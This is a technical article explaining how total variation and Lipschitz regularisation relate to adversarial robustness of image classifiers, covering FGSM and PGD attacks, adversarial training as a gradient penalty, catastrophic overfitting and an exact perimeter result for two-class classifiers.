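# Total variation and Lipschitz regularisation for adversarial robustness

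## Adversarial perturbations and two measures of how fast a function changes

Total variation regularisation and Lipschitz regularisation are two ways of training a classifier so that a small change to its input causes only a small change in its output. Regularisation means adding a term to the training objective, or a constraint on the model, that favours some of the functions that fit the training data over others. Researchers use both methods for adversarial robustness, a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. Total variation regularisation limits a function's total variation, which is its rate of change summed over its whole domain, while Lipschitz regularisation limits its Lipschitz constant, which is its fastest rate of change anywhere in the domain.

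### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, scores each class, and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the shortest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every image and network they tried.

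The targeted changes were far smaller than the random noise the same networks could tolerate. One small network, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, misclassified 1.54% of ordinary test images. Targeted changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on 4.3% of them. So the direction of a change matters much more than its size, and testing a model with random noise reveals little about its worst-case performance.

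*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple account of why such directions exist. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs. If the weights have average size m and every input moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n. This rise grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only ε. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1 in both cases, the score rises by about 0.8 on a 784-pixel MNIST digit and by about 150 on a 224 by 224 colour image. Neural networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

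Any claim about robustness therefore needs a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. The meaning of ε depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.01 has ℓ∞ size 0.01 and ℓ2 size 0.28, whereas changing one pixel by 0.28 has size 0.28 in both norms. An ℓ2 budget of 0.28 allows both changes, but an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 allows only the first.

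### Training on the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training: training on the worst perturbed version of each example that an attack can find within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

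Here θ is the network's weights, x an input, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and L the loss, which training is meant to reduce. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, one attacks each batch of images and takes an ordinary training step on the attacked versions. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for ordinary networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and his co-authors. For two classes, the min-max problem also amounts to ordinary training plus a form of total variation. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) starts from this result.

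Two attacks recur throughout this literature. Both use the input gradient, which gives for each pixel the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

If the loss were exactly linear near x, FGSM would be the best possible attack under an ℓ∞ budget, because it moves every pixel as far as the budget allows in the direction that increases the loss. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best single step is the gradient scaled to length ε. FGSM takes little compute and is often sufficient. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of one undefended network to 89.4%.

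Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection. Whenever a step leaves the allowed region around the original image, PGD moves the result back to the nearest point inside it. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss where FGSM would overshoot or move in the wrong direction. For small perturbation budgets, the loss is often nearly linear and the two attacks produce similar perturbations.

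To test whether PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and his co-authors restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart but had almost equal losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They noted that isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist.

### Total variation, Tikhonov and Lipschitz

An attack works when the output changes quickly near the input, and there is more than one way to measure how quickly a whole function changes. If a function u returns one number for each input, such as the score of a class, then the length of its gradient at a point x, |∇u(x)|, is its slope there in the steepest direction. This gives a slope at every point, but a penalty must be a single number for the whole function.

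The Lᵖ norms supply one. They raise the slope to the power p, integrate over the domain X, and take the p-th root. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, place three classical regularisers in this family:

$$\mathrm{TV}(u)=\int_X |\nabla u|\,dx, \qquad \int_X |\nabla u|^2\,dx, \qquad \sup_{x\in X}|\nabla u(x)|$$

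The first is total variation, the L1 norm of the gradient. The second is the squared L2 norm, and penalising it is called Tikhonov regularisation. The third is the L∞ norm, the steepest slope anywhere (ignoring sets of points with zero volume). As p grows, the Lp norm gives more weight to the steepest places, and at p = ∞ it depends only on the steepest slope.

The Lipschitz constant has a definition of its own that does not mention gradients. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of points:

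$$\mathrm{Lip}(u)=\sup_{x\neq y}\frac{|u(x)-u(y)|}{\|x-y\|}$$

If Lip(u) = 3, moving the input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.3. By Rademacher's theorem, a function with a finite Lipschitz constant has a gradient at almost every point. On a convex domain, the largest gradient length, which is the third quantity above, equals the Lipschitz constant. In outline, the change in u along the straight line from x to y is at most the steepest slope times the distance, so the constant is no larger than the largest gradient length. Conversely, the slope at a point is a limit of ratios of output change to input distance, and none of these ratios exceeds the constant. The domain needs to be convex so that the straight line stays inside it. On a horseshoe-shaped domain, a function with gentle slopes everywhere can take very different values at the two tips, even though they are close together.

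Total variation and the Lipschitz constant both involve two norms, which are easy to confuse. The first measures the size of the gradient at a single point, or the slope there, and the right choice depends on the norm used to limit the attacker's perturbation. The second, the Lᵖ norm, combines the slopes at all points into one number. The two measures differ only in how they combine the slopes.

A one-dimensional ramp shows how total variation and the Lipschitz constant differ. If u rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a width of 1, its slope is 1 throughout, so its total variation and Lipschitz constant are both 1. If u makes the same rise over a width of 0.1, the slope is 10, so the Lipschitz constant increases to 10 while the total variation remains 10 × 0.1 = 1. A zigzag of ten of these steeper ramps, alternately up and down, increases the total variation to 10 but leaves the Lipschitz constant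 at 10.

| Function on the interval from 0 to 1 | Total variation | Squared L2 norm | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp of width 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp of width 0.1, flat elsewhere | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Zigzag of ten ramps of width 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The total variation of a function that only increases is its total rise, however that rise is distributed. Penalising total variation therefore doesn't favour a gentle slope over a sudden jump, though it does remove unnecessary oscillations. Penalising the Lipschitz constant rules out jumps, but the penalty is the same for one steep section as for ten equally steep ones.

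If the ramp keeps narrowing, it becomes a jump. The total variation stays at 1 while the other two quantities grow without limit. The integral of |∇u| no longer makes sense at a jump, so mathematicians use a definition that needs no derivative of u. Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues (2009), in *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis*, give it as

$$\mathrm{TV}(u)=\sup\Big\{-\int_X u\;\mathrm{div}\,\varphi\;dx \;:\; |\varphi(x)|\le 1\Big\}$$

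where φ ranges over smooth vector fields that vanish near the edge of the domain, and div φ is the divergence of φ, the sum of the rates at which each component changes along its own axis. All the differentiation falls on φ. For a smooth u, integration by parts brings back the integral of |∇u|. For a function with a jump, the formula charges the height of the jump times the length of its edge. A white square (value 1) with sides of 0.5 on a black background (value 0) therefore has total variation 2, the length of its outline.

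A yes/no classifier equals 1 on one side of its decision boundary and 0 on the other. Its total variation is the length or area of that boundary, called the perimeter. The classifier's Lipschitz constant is infinite unless it gives the same answer everywhere. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people speak of a classifier's Lipschitz constant, they mean that of its scores, which vary continuously.

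### Where the two tools come from

Total variation entered applied mathematics as a way of cleaning up images. Rudin, Fatemi and Osher (1992), in *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms*, proposed it for denoising. Given a noisy image g, one looks for the image u that minimises, up to constant factors,

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(u)+\int_X |u(x)-g(x)|^2\,dx$$

The second term keeps u close to the data, and the weight λ sets how strongly to smooth. Getreuer (2012), in *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman*, describes the total variation term as discouraging oscillation while still allowing jumps. This suits photographs, which are full of sharp outlines. Tikhonov regularisation blurs those outlines because it squares the slope, which penalises sharp edges too heavily.

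Chambolle and his co-authors solve the simplest case by hand, where g is a one-dimensional step equal to 0 on the left half of the interval and 1 on the right. For any λ below 1/2, the minimiser is a step at the same place, from λ up to 1 − λ, so the edge stays sharp and only the contrast shrinks. Once λ reaches 1/2, the minimiser is constant.

Finlay and his co-authors trace Lipschitz regularisation to inpainting, which fills in a missing part of an image from what surrounds it, and to the extension of functions. In the extension problem, the values of a function are known on the boundary of a region, and the goal is to continue it inside with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. Training a classifier looks rather similar, because the labels are known at the training points and the model has to fill in everything between them.

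Minimising the Lipschitz constant and minimising total variation can give different functions between data points. Suppose the value is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Only the straight line between these points has the smallest Lipschitz constant, but any function through them that never decreases has the smallest total variation, even if it jumps right next to one of them. An attacker could exploit such a jump with a tiny perturbation of the data point, so small total variation alone gives no protection there. Minimising the Lipschitz constant doesn't always determine the function either. If we add a third data point with value 1 at x = 3, the first two points still fix the smallest constant at 1, and the function can rise and fall between x = 1 and x = 3 as long as its slope stays between -1 and 1.

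Total variation minimisation, a defence with a confusingly similar name, changes the input image rather than the classifier. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo and colleagues used the 1992 denoising idea to filter images before classification, hoping to smooth away the attacker's changes. The filter reduces the total variation of the image as a function of pixel position, whereas regularisation in the present sense applies to the classifier as a function of the whole image. Attacks adapted to the filter defeated it. Brau and his co-authors report that input transformations commonly failed this way, tending to work against known attacks until someone built a stronger one.

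### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

A defence is judged by its clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unperturbed test inputs, and its robust accuracy, which is accuracy on test inputs under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy is an upper estimate, because a stronger attack may lower it. Mądry and his co-authors trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed the attacker to change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Clean accuracy was 87.3%. Robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The network was the same each time, so accuracy was about ten points higher under FGSM than under 20-step PGD only because FGSM, a one-step attack, is weaker.

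Computing the true worst-case accuracy is NP-complete for standard networks, which makes it impractical for networks of any interesting size. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on it. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. A known Lipschitz constant is one way to obtain such proofs. The definition requires a correct answer as well as a proof because a model can give the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood of an image.

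Some authors, including Brau and his colleagues, use "robust accuracy" only for the true worst-case accuracy, which lies between the certified and measured values. If a model has a certified accuracy of 30% and a measured robust accuracy of 46% at the same budget and norm, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 46%. The gap may come from a weak attack or a loose proof, and it is impossible to determine which from the two numbers alone.

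## Why one-step adversarial training acts as a total variation penalty

For small perturbation budgets, training on images attacked with a single gradient step is, to a first approximation, ordinary training plus a penalty on the average size of the input gradient. The penalty arises from the changed images, without adding a smoothness term to the objective. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) derived this result in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* and interpreted the penalty as total variation.

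### From the attacked loss to a gradient penalty

Take one image x with its correct label, hold the network's weights fixed, and write L(x) for the loss and g for its input gradient. If the loss is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives the loss at a perturbed image as

$$L(x+\delta)=L(x)+g\cdot\delta+R(\delta)$$

The term g·δ is how much the loss would change if it were exactly linear. The remainder R(δ) comes from curvature and is at most a constant times ε² for perturbations of size at most ε.

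The attacker cannot change L(x), and for small ε the remainder is much smaller than the linear term. The attack therefore comes down to making g·δ as large as the budget allows. By definition, that maximum is ε times the dual norm of g:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This is because g·δ is the sum of gᵢδᵢ over the pixels, and each term is at most ε|gᵢ|. FGSM reaches this maximum at every pixel by moving it by ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ, so the total is ε‖g‖₁.

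Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation is the gradient scaled to length ε, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it gives ε‖g‖₂.

Averaging over the data gives the result:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[L(x)\big]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla L(x)\|_*\big]+O(\varepsilon^2)$$

The same formula describes training on FGSM images, since FGSM maximises the linear term and its loss differs from the true worst case only by order ε². The weight update also matches the formula's, even though adversarial training normally treats the perturbation as fixed when it updates the weights. Under ℓ∞ this doesn't affect the update, because the sign of g doesn't change when the weights move slightly, unless an entry of g crosses zero.

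Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derived the same penalty for a slightly different objective, which averages the loss on the clean image with the loss on the attacked one. The penalty has weight ε/2 because only half of this objective contains the attack. They also explain why random noise does much less damage than an attack. The contributions of the pixels add up in an attack but mostly cancel under random noise. If all entries of g have the same size, then for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, FGSM raises the linear term by √3072, or about 55, times as much as a typical random choice of signs with the same ε.

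The formula also corrects Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate of how vulnerability grows with image size. They assumed the same average weight for small and large images, but networks usually start training with weights whose typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. With this scaling, the linear score on the large colour photograph would rise by about 11 instead of 150.

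Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this square-root growth for a wide class of networks at the start of training. They then enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and found the same growth in trained networks, except under strong adversarial training.

### A numerical example

For logistic regression, we can compute the worst case exactly and compare it with the approximation. The model computes a score w·x + b, the label y is +1 or −1, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−y·score)). Suppose the weights are (3, −4), the score is 1 and the label is +1. The loss is then ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313. The input gradient is −0.269 times the weights, or about (−0.81, 1.08), with an ℓ1 norm of 1.88 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.34.

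With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the worst attack lowers the first input by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05. The score falls by 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, to 0.65, and the loss rises to 0.420. The first-order estimate of the loss is 0.313 + 0.05 × 1.88 = 0.407.

| Attack norm | ε | Exact worst loss | First-order value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.420 | 0.407 | 0.013 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 0.913 | 0.690 | 0.223 |
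| ℓ2 | 0.05 | 0.387 | 0.380 | 0.006 |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.582 | 0.111 |

Quadrupling the budget multiplies the error by about 17.6 under ℓ∞ and 17.4 under ℓ2. An error exactly proportional to ε² would grow by a factor of 16, and the cubic and higher terms account for the rest. The approximation is always too low here because the logistic loss is convex and so lies above its tangent.

The first-order approximation can get the classification wrong as well as the loss. At ε = 0.2 in ℓ∞, the score falls to −0.4 and the model misclassifies the point. The first-order estimate of the loss is 0.690, just below the value of 0.693 at the decision boundary, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the model still classifies the point correctly under attack.

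### Linear models

In the example, only the approximation of the loss is inexact. FGSM still finds the worst perturbation, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. For a two-class linear model, y(w·x + b) is the margin when the classification is correct, and it is negative when the classification is wrong. An attack with budget ε can reduce it by exactly ε‖w‖\*, so the worst-case loss is

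$$\ln\!\Big(1+e^{-\left[\,y(w\cdot x+b)\;-\;\varepsilon\|w\|_*\right]}\Big)$$

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, interpreted this geometrically for ℓ2 attacks. The margin equals ‖w‖₂ times the point's distance from the decision boundary, so adversarial training behaves as if every point were ε closer to the boundary. In the example, the distance is 1/5 = 0.2, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 is just enough to move the point to the boundary, where the loss is 0.693.

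The formula resembles weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖ to the loss to keep the weights small. In adversarial training, however, the norm sits inside the loss function, so its effect depends on the margin. With ε = 0.05 and the same weights, ℓ1 weight decay with coefficient ε always adds 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 to the loss. To first order, the adversarial penalty adds 0.094 at a margin of 1 and 0.002 at a margin of 5. At a margin of −5, where the point is badly misclassified, it adds 0.348, almost the same as weight decay.

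Goodfellow and his co-authors considered this an advantage of adversarial training, because the penalty fades once the model classifies a point confidently. Galloway and his co-authors objected that the penalty fades only when the confident prediction is also correct, and that a large perturbation budget can prevent the model from making such predictions. When they trained logistic regression to tell handwritten threes from sevens with ε = 0.25, the penalty did not vanish. The trained model classified about 96% of clean images and 71% of FGSM images correctly, while an undefended model classified only 1% of the FGSM images correctly.

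However, their FGSM-trained model did no better than chance when an attacker set a small number of well-chosen pixels to 1. The derivation suggests that this happened because an ℓ1 penalty limits the sum of the weights' absolute values but allows a few large weights, which an attack on a few pixels exploits. The penalty protects against attacks bounded in the norm it was derived from, so protection against other attacks has to be checked separately.

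### The approximation in trained networks

In a neural network, both the scores and the loss are nonlinear, so how well the first-order approximation holds must be tested empirically. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. They trained some with a direct penalty on the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the input gradient, and others with one-step attacks or seven-step PGD. If the approximation holds, a gradient penalty and the matching attack should produce similar networks.

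With their strengths on a common scale, the training methods had nearly identical curves for accuracy, average gradient norm and vulnerability. Vulnerability also followed the average gradient norm almost exactly, regardless of the training method. Even networks trained with PGD, which doesn't rely on a single linear step, fell on the same curve.

This is good evidence that the gradient term accounts for most of the vulnerability to small attacks. But the attacks in this comparison changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 on the scale of 0 to 255. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8, about six times as large, so an error of order ε² would be nearly forty times as large.

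### How well the name fits

The name "total variation" is accurate in that the penalty averages the size of the gradient, whereas a Tikhonov penalty would average its square, but the name is loose in other respects.

Total variation adds up slopes over the whole input space, whereas the adversarial penalty averages them over the data. If ρ is the density of the data, the expected penalty is

$$\varepsilon\int_X \|\nabla L(x)\|_*\,\rho(x)\,dx$$

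A region where no images occur contributes nothing to the penalty, however steep the function is there. In practice, training evaluates the gradient only at a finite set of images. In their paper on Lipschitz regularised networks, Finlay, Calder and colleagues first write the penalty as the total variation of the model over the whole domain, then replace it with an average of loss gradients over the training images to make it computable.

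Averaging the gradient norm over the training images can miss much of the total variation. A function can be flat around every training image and steep between them, so the average is zero but the total variation is large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found something similar in real networks. As training continued, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap was wider for larger images.

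The penalty also applies to the loss, not to the model's scores. In the logistic example, the score has an ℓ1 slope of 7 at every point, but the loss has a slope of 1.88 at a margin of 1 and 0.047 at a margin of 5. A model can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident on its training images while its scores remain just as steep.

With ten classes there are ten scores, and the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of their gradients. This sum can be small even when the individual gradients are large, so a small penalty is weaker evidence of smoothness than a small total variation of the scores would be.

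The penalty also differs from true total variation in how it treats jumps. Total variation includes them, but a gradient measured at data points almost always misses them, so the penalty would be zero for a yes/no classifier, however long its decision boundary. An exact result exists for such classifiers, but it compares values within distance ε instead of using gradients. For a network trained on a smooth loss, "data-weighted total variation of the loss" would be a more accurate name for the penalty, though it describes the average over the whole data distribution better than the average over a training set.

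### When one-step training collapses

In the logistic example, the first-order value was wrong, but FGSM still found the worst perturbation. With a neural network, FGSM can miss the worst perturbation because the direction of the input gradient can change within the perturbation budget.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the name catastrophic overfitting to what can happen next. During one-step adversarial training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts:

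| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Using a random starting point kept one-step training from collapsing, and the best version took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD. However, training still collapsed when the step was larger.

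The first-order formula helps explain how a network can lose all its robustness while training seems to go well. Training lowers the loss on the FGSM image, which is the sum of the clean loss, the gradient penalty and the remainder. It acts as a gradient penalty only while the remainder is small, and nothing in the objective keeps it small. The network can also lower the sum by curving the loss sharply, so that it dips at the point where FGSM lands and stays high elsewhere within the budget.

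*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, a few one-step attacks begin to lower the loss instead of raising it. This fits this account, because the gradient term is never negative, so the loss can fall only if the remainder is negative and larger in magnitude than the gradient term. The thesis calls these cases abnormal adversarial examples and finds that penalising them prevents the collapse.

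### Measuring and restoring local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how far the linear picture holds during training. They compared the direction of the input gradient at an image with its direction at a random point η away, within the budget, and called the average cosine of the angle between the two gradient alignment:

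$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\,\nabla L(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

Alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, and it is close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. In a network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. For more than twenty epochs before that, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step was almost as effective as many.

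The collapse doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image). One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps because training needs perturbations from throughout the allowed region, whereas plain FGSM always moves every pixel by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting ten-step PGD to full-size changes too. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so more varied perturbations do not explain the benefit of a random start.

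They attribute this to the length of the perturbation. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, and the error of the linear approximation grows with the square of this length. Starting from a random point and then clipping the result to the budget shortens the perturbation on average, to about the length that plain FGSM produces with a step size of 7/255.

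With early stopping for all networks, plain FGSM reached 36.4% robust accuracy with the full step and 45.4% with that smaller step, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. A random start prevents the problem only at smaller budgets. It worked up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. Unlike the gradient penalties, it penalises only changes in the gradients' direction, not their length. This keeps FGSM accurate, and the FGSM training itself reduces the slope. With GradAlign, one-step training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255, or in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. Training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM because it requires differentiating through the input gradient.

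FGSM training does not always collapse without GradAlign. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, plain FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

### Newer accounts of the collapse

*SORA* (2026) still treats catastrophic overfitting as an open problem for fast training, and groups the remedies by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the step size during training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the training attack to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that a network has learned to respond to in a special way. That would fit the jump in FGSM accuracy, since the network may be recognising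 the perturbation itself. Both accounts are compatible with a loss of local linearity, but neither establishes which change comes first.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) mainly adds evidence about timing. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the network many times within each epoch. The drop in robustness took about 75 batches, where a batch is the small group of images used for one weight update. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32. The one-step attack therefore diverged from the PGD attack before the network lost its robustness, as expected if curvature causes the collapse. This order doesn't prove the cause, since a third change could produce both the divergence and the collapse.

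Over the 100 batches that contained the collapse, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then tested weights along a straight line from a running average of the recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so minimising it would do almost nothing to restore robustness. After the collapse, PGD with only three steps hid the damage by giving a robust accuracy of 86%, a clear case of gradient masking.

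Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under ten-step PGD after each epoch and, if it has dropped, reset the weights to their running average. This prevented a lasting collapse in every run when combined with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the scores on clean and attacked images. Without the reset, the same method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. The reset did not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts along with the weights.

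## The exact result for two classes: adversarial training shortens the decision boundary

The gradient penalty only approximates adversarial training, and only when the budget is small. For classifiers that output one of two labels, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved that for every budget ε the error rate under attack exactly equals the ordinary error rate plus ε times a perimeter, which is the length of the decision boundary weighted by the data close to it. Adversarial training of such a classifier therefore trades ordinary errors against boundary length.

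### Counting the points an attacker can reach

A yes/no classifier amounts to a region A of the input space, whose points it labels 1. It labels everything outside A, written Aᶜ, as 0. Let ρ₀(S) be the share of all data that belongs to class 0 and lies in a region S, and define ρ₁(S) in the same way for class 1. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average, called the risk, is the error rate:

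$$R(A)=\rho_0(A)+\rho_1(A^c)$$

The region that minimises this risk is called the Bayes classifier. It labels a point 1 wherever class 1 is denser than class 0. Where the two are equally dense, either label gives the same risk.

Now let an attacker move every input by less than ε. A class-0 point counts as an error if any point of A lies within reach. Some of these class-0 points are inside A and were errors already. The others are outside A but closer than ε to it. Similarly, the class-1 errors are the points outside A, which were wrong already, and the points inside A that are closer than ε to its edge. Adding these up gives the risk under attack:

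$$R_\varepsilon(A)=R(A)+\rho_0\{x\notin A:\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\}+\rho_1\{x\in A:\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\}$$

The two extra terms measure the data in two strips along the boundary, class 0 in the outer strip and class 1 in the inner one. Dividing their sum by ε gives the nonlocal perimeter Per_ε(A), so that

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=R(A)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$$

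A strip of width ε along a boundary of length ℓ has an area of about εℓ, so the probability mass in the strip, divided by ε, is about ℓ times the data density. The perimeter is called nonlocal because it depends on data up to ε away from the boundary.

The count requires no gradient or approximation, and it works for both finite training sets and continuous distributions. It also works for any attack norm, though the norm affects the width of the strips. Under an ℓ2 budget, the width is ε everywhere. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can move further along diagonals, so the strips beside a 45-degree boundary in the plane are √2 times as wide. In general, the width is ε times the dual norm of the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, the same dual norm that appears in the gradient penalty.

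One could object that this is only bookkeeping, since anyone can subtract R from R_ε and call the difference a perimeter. But the difference does behave like a length. It is submodular, which means that the union and the intersection of two regions together never have more perimeter than the two regions themselves:

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A\cup B)+\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A\cap B)\le \mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)+\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(B)$$

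Ordinary perimeters also have this property, and most of the theory below depends on it. As ε shrinks, the nonlocal perimeter approaches a true weighted length. Unlike ordinary length, it usually changes when the labels of the two regions are swapped, because only correctly classified points in the strips count towards it.

When the two classes don't overlap, some region Ω contains all the class-1 data and no class-0 data, and R(A) is the share of data on which A and Ω disagree. Minimising R_ε then means approximating Ω by a region with a short boundary, which closely resembles total variation denoising of a black-and-white image.

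### A pocket on a line

Suppose the inputs are points on a line. Class 0 has density 1 everywhere, while class 1 has density 2 in a pocket of width 0.5 and is absent nearby. (These densities don't add up to 1, but rescaling them would not change any comparison.) Without an attacker, labelling the pocket 1 misclassifies the class-0 points inside it, which have a mass of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Labelling everything 0 misclassifies the class-1 points in the pocket, which have a mass of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The Bayes classifier therefore labels the pocket 1.

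With an attacker, deleting the pocket still gives an error of 1.0, because there is no boundary left to attack. Labelling exactly the pocket 1 now gives an error of 0.5 + 6ε, up from 0.5, because the outer strips contain 2ε of class-0 data and the inner strips contain 4ε of class-1 data.

Widening the region by ε on each side lowers the total to 0.5 + 4ε. The attacker can no longer push any class-1 point out of the region, which removes 4ε from the total. The wider region contains another 2ε of class-0 data, and its outer strips still contain 2ε.

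| Region labelled 1 | Ordinary risk | ε × perimeter | Risk at ε = 0.1 | Risk at ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pocket exactly | 0.5 | 6ε | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| The pocket widened by ε on each side | 0.5 + 2ε | 2ε | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best classifier keeps the widened pocket at ε = 0.1 and deletes it at ε = 0.15. The switch happens at ε = 0.125, where 0.5 + 4ε = 1.0.

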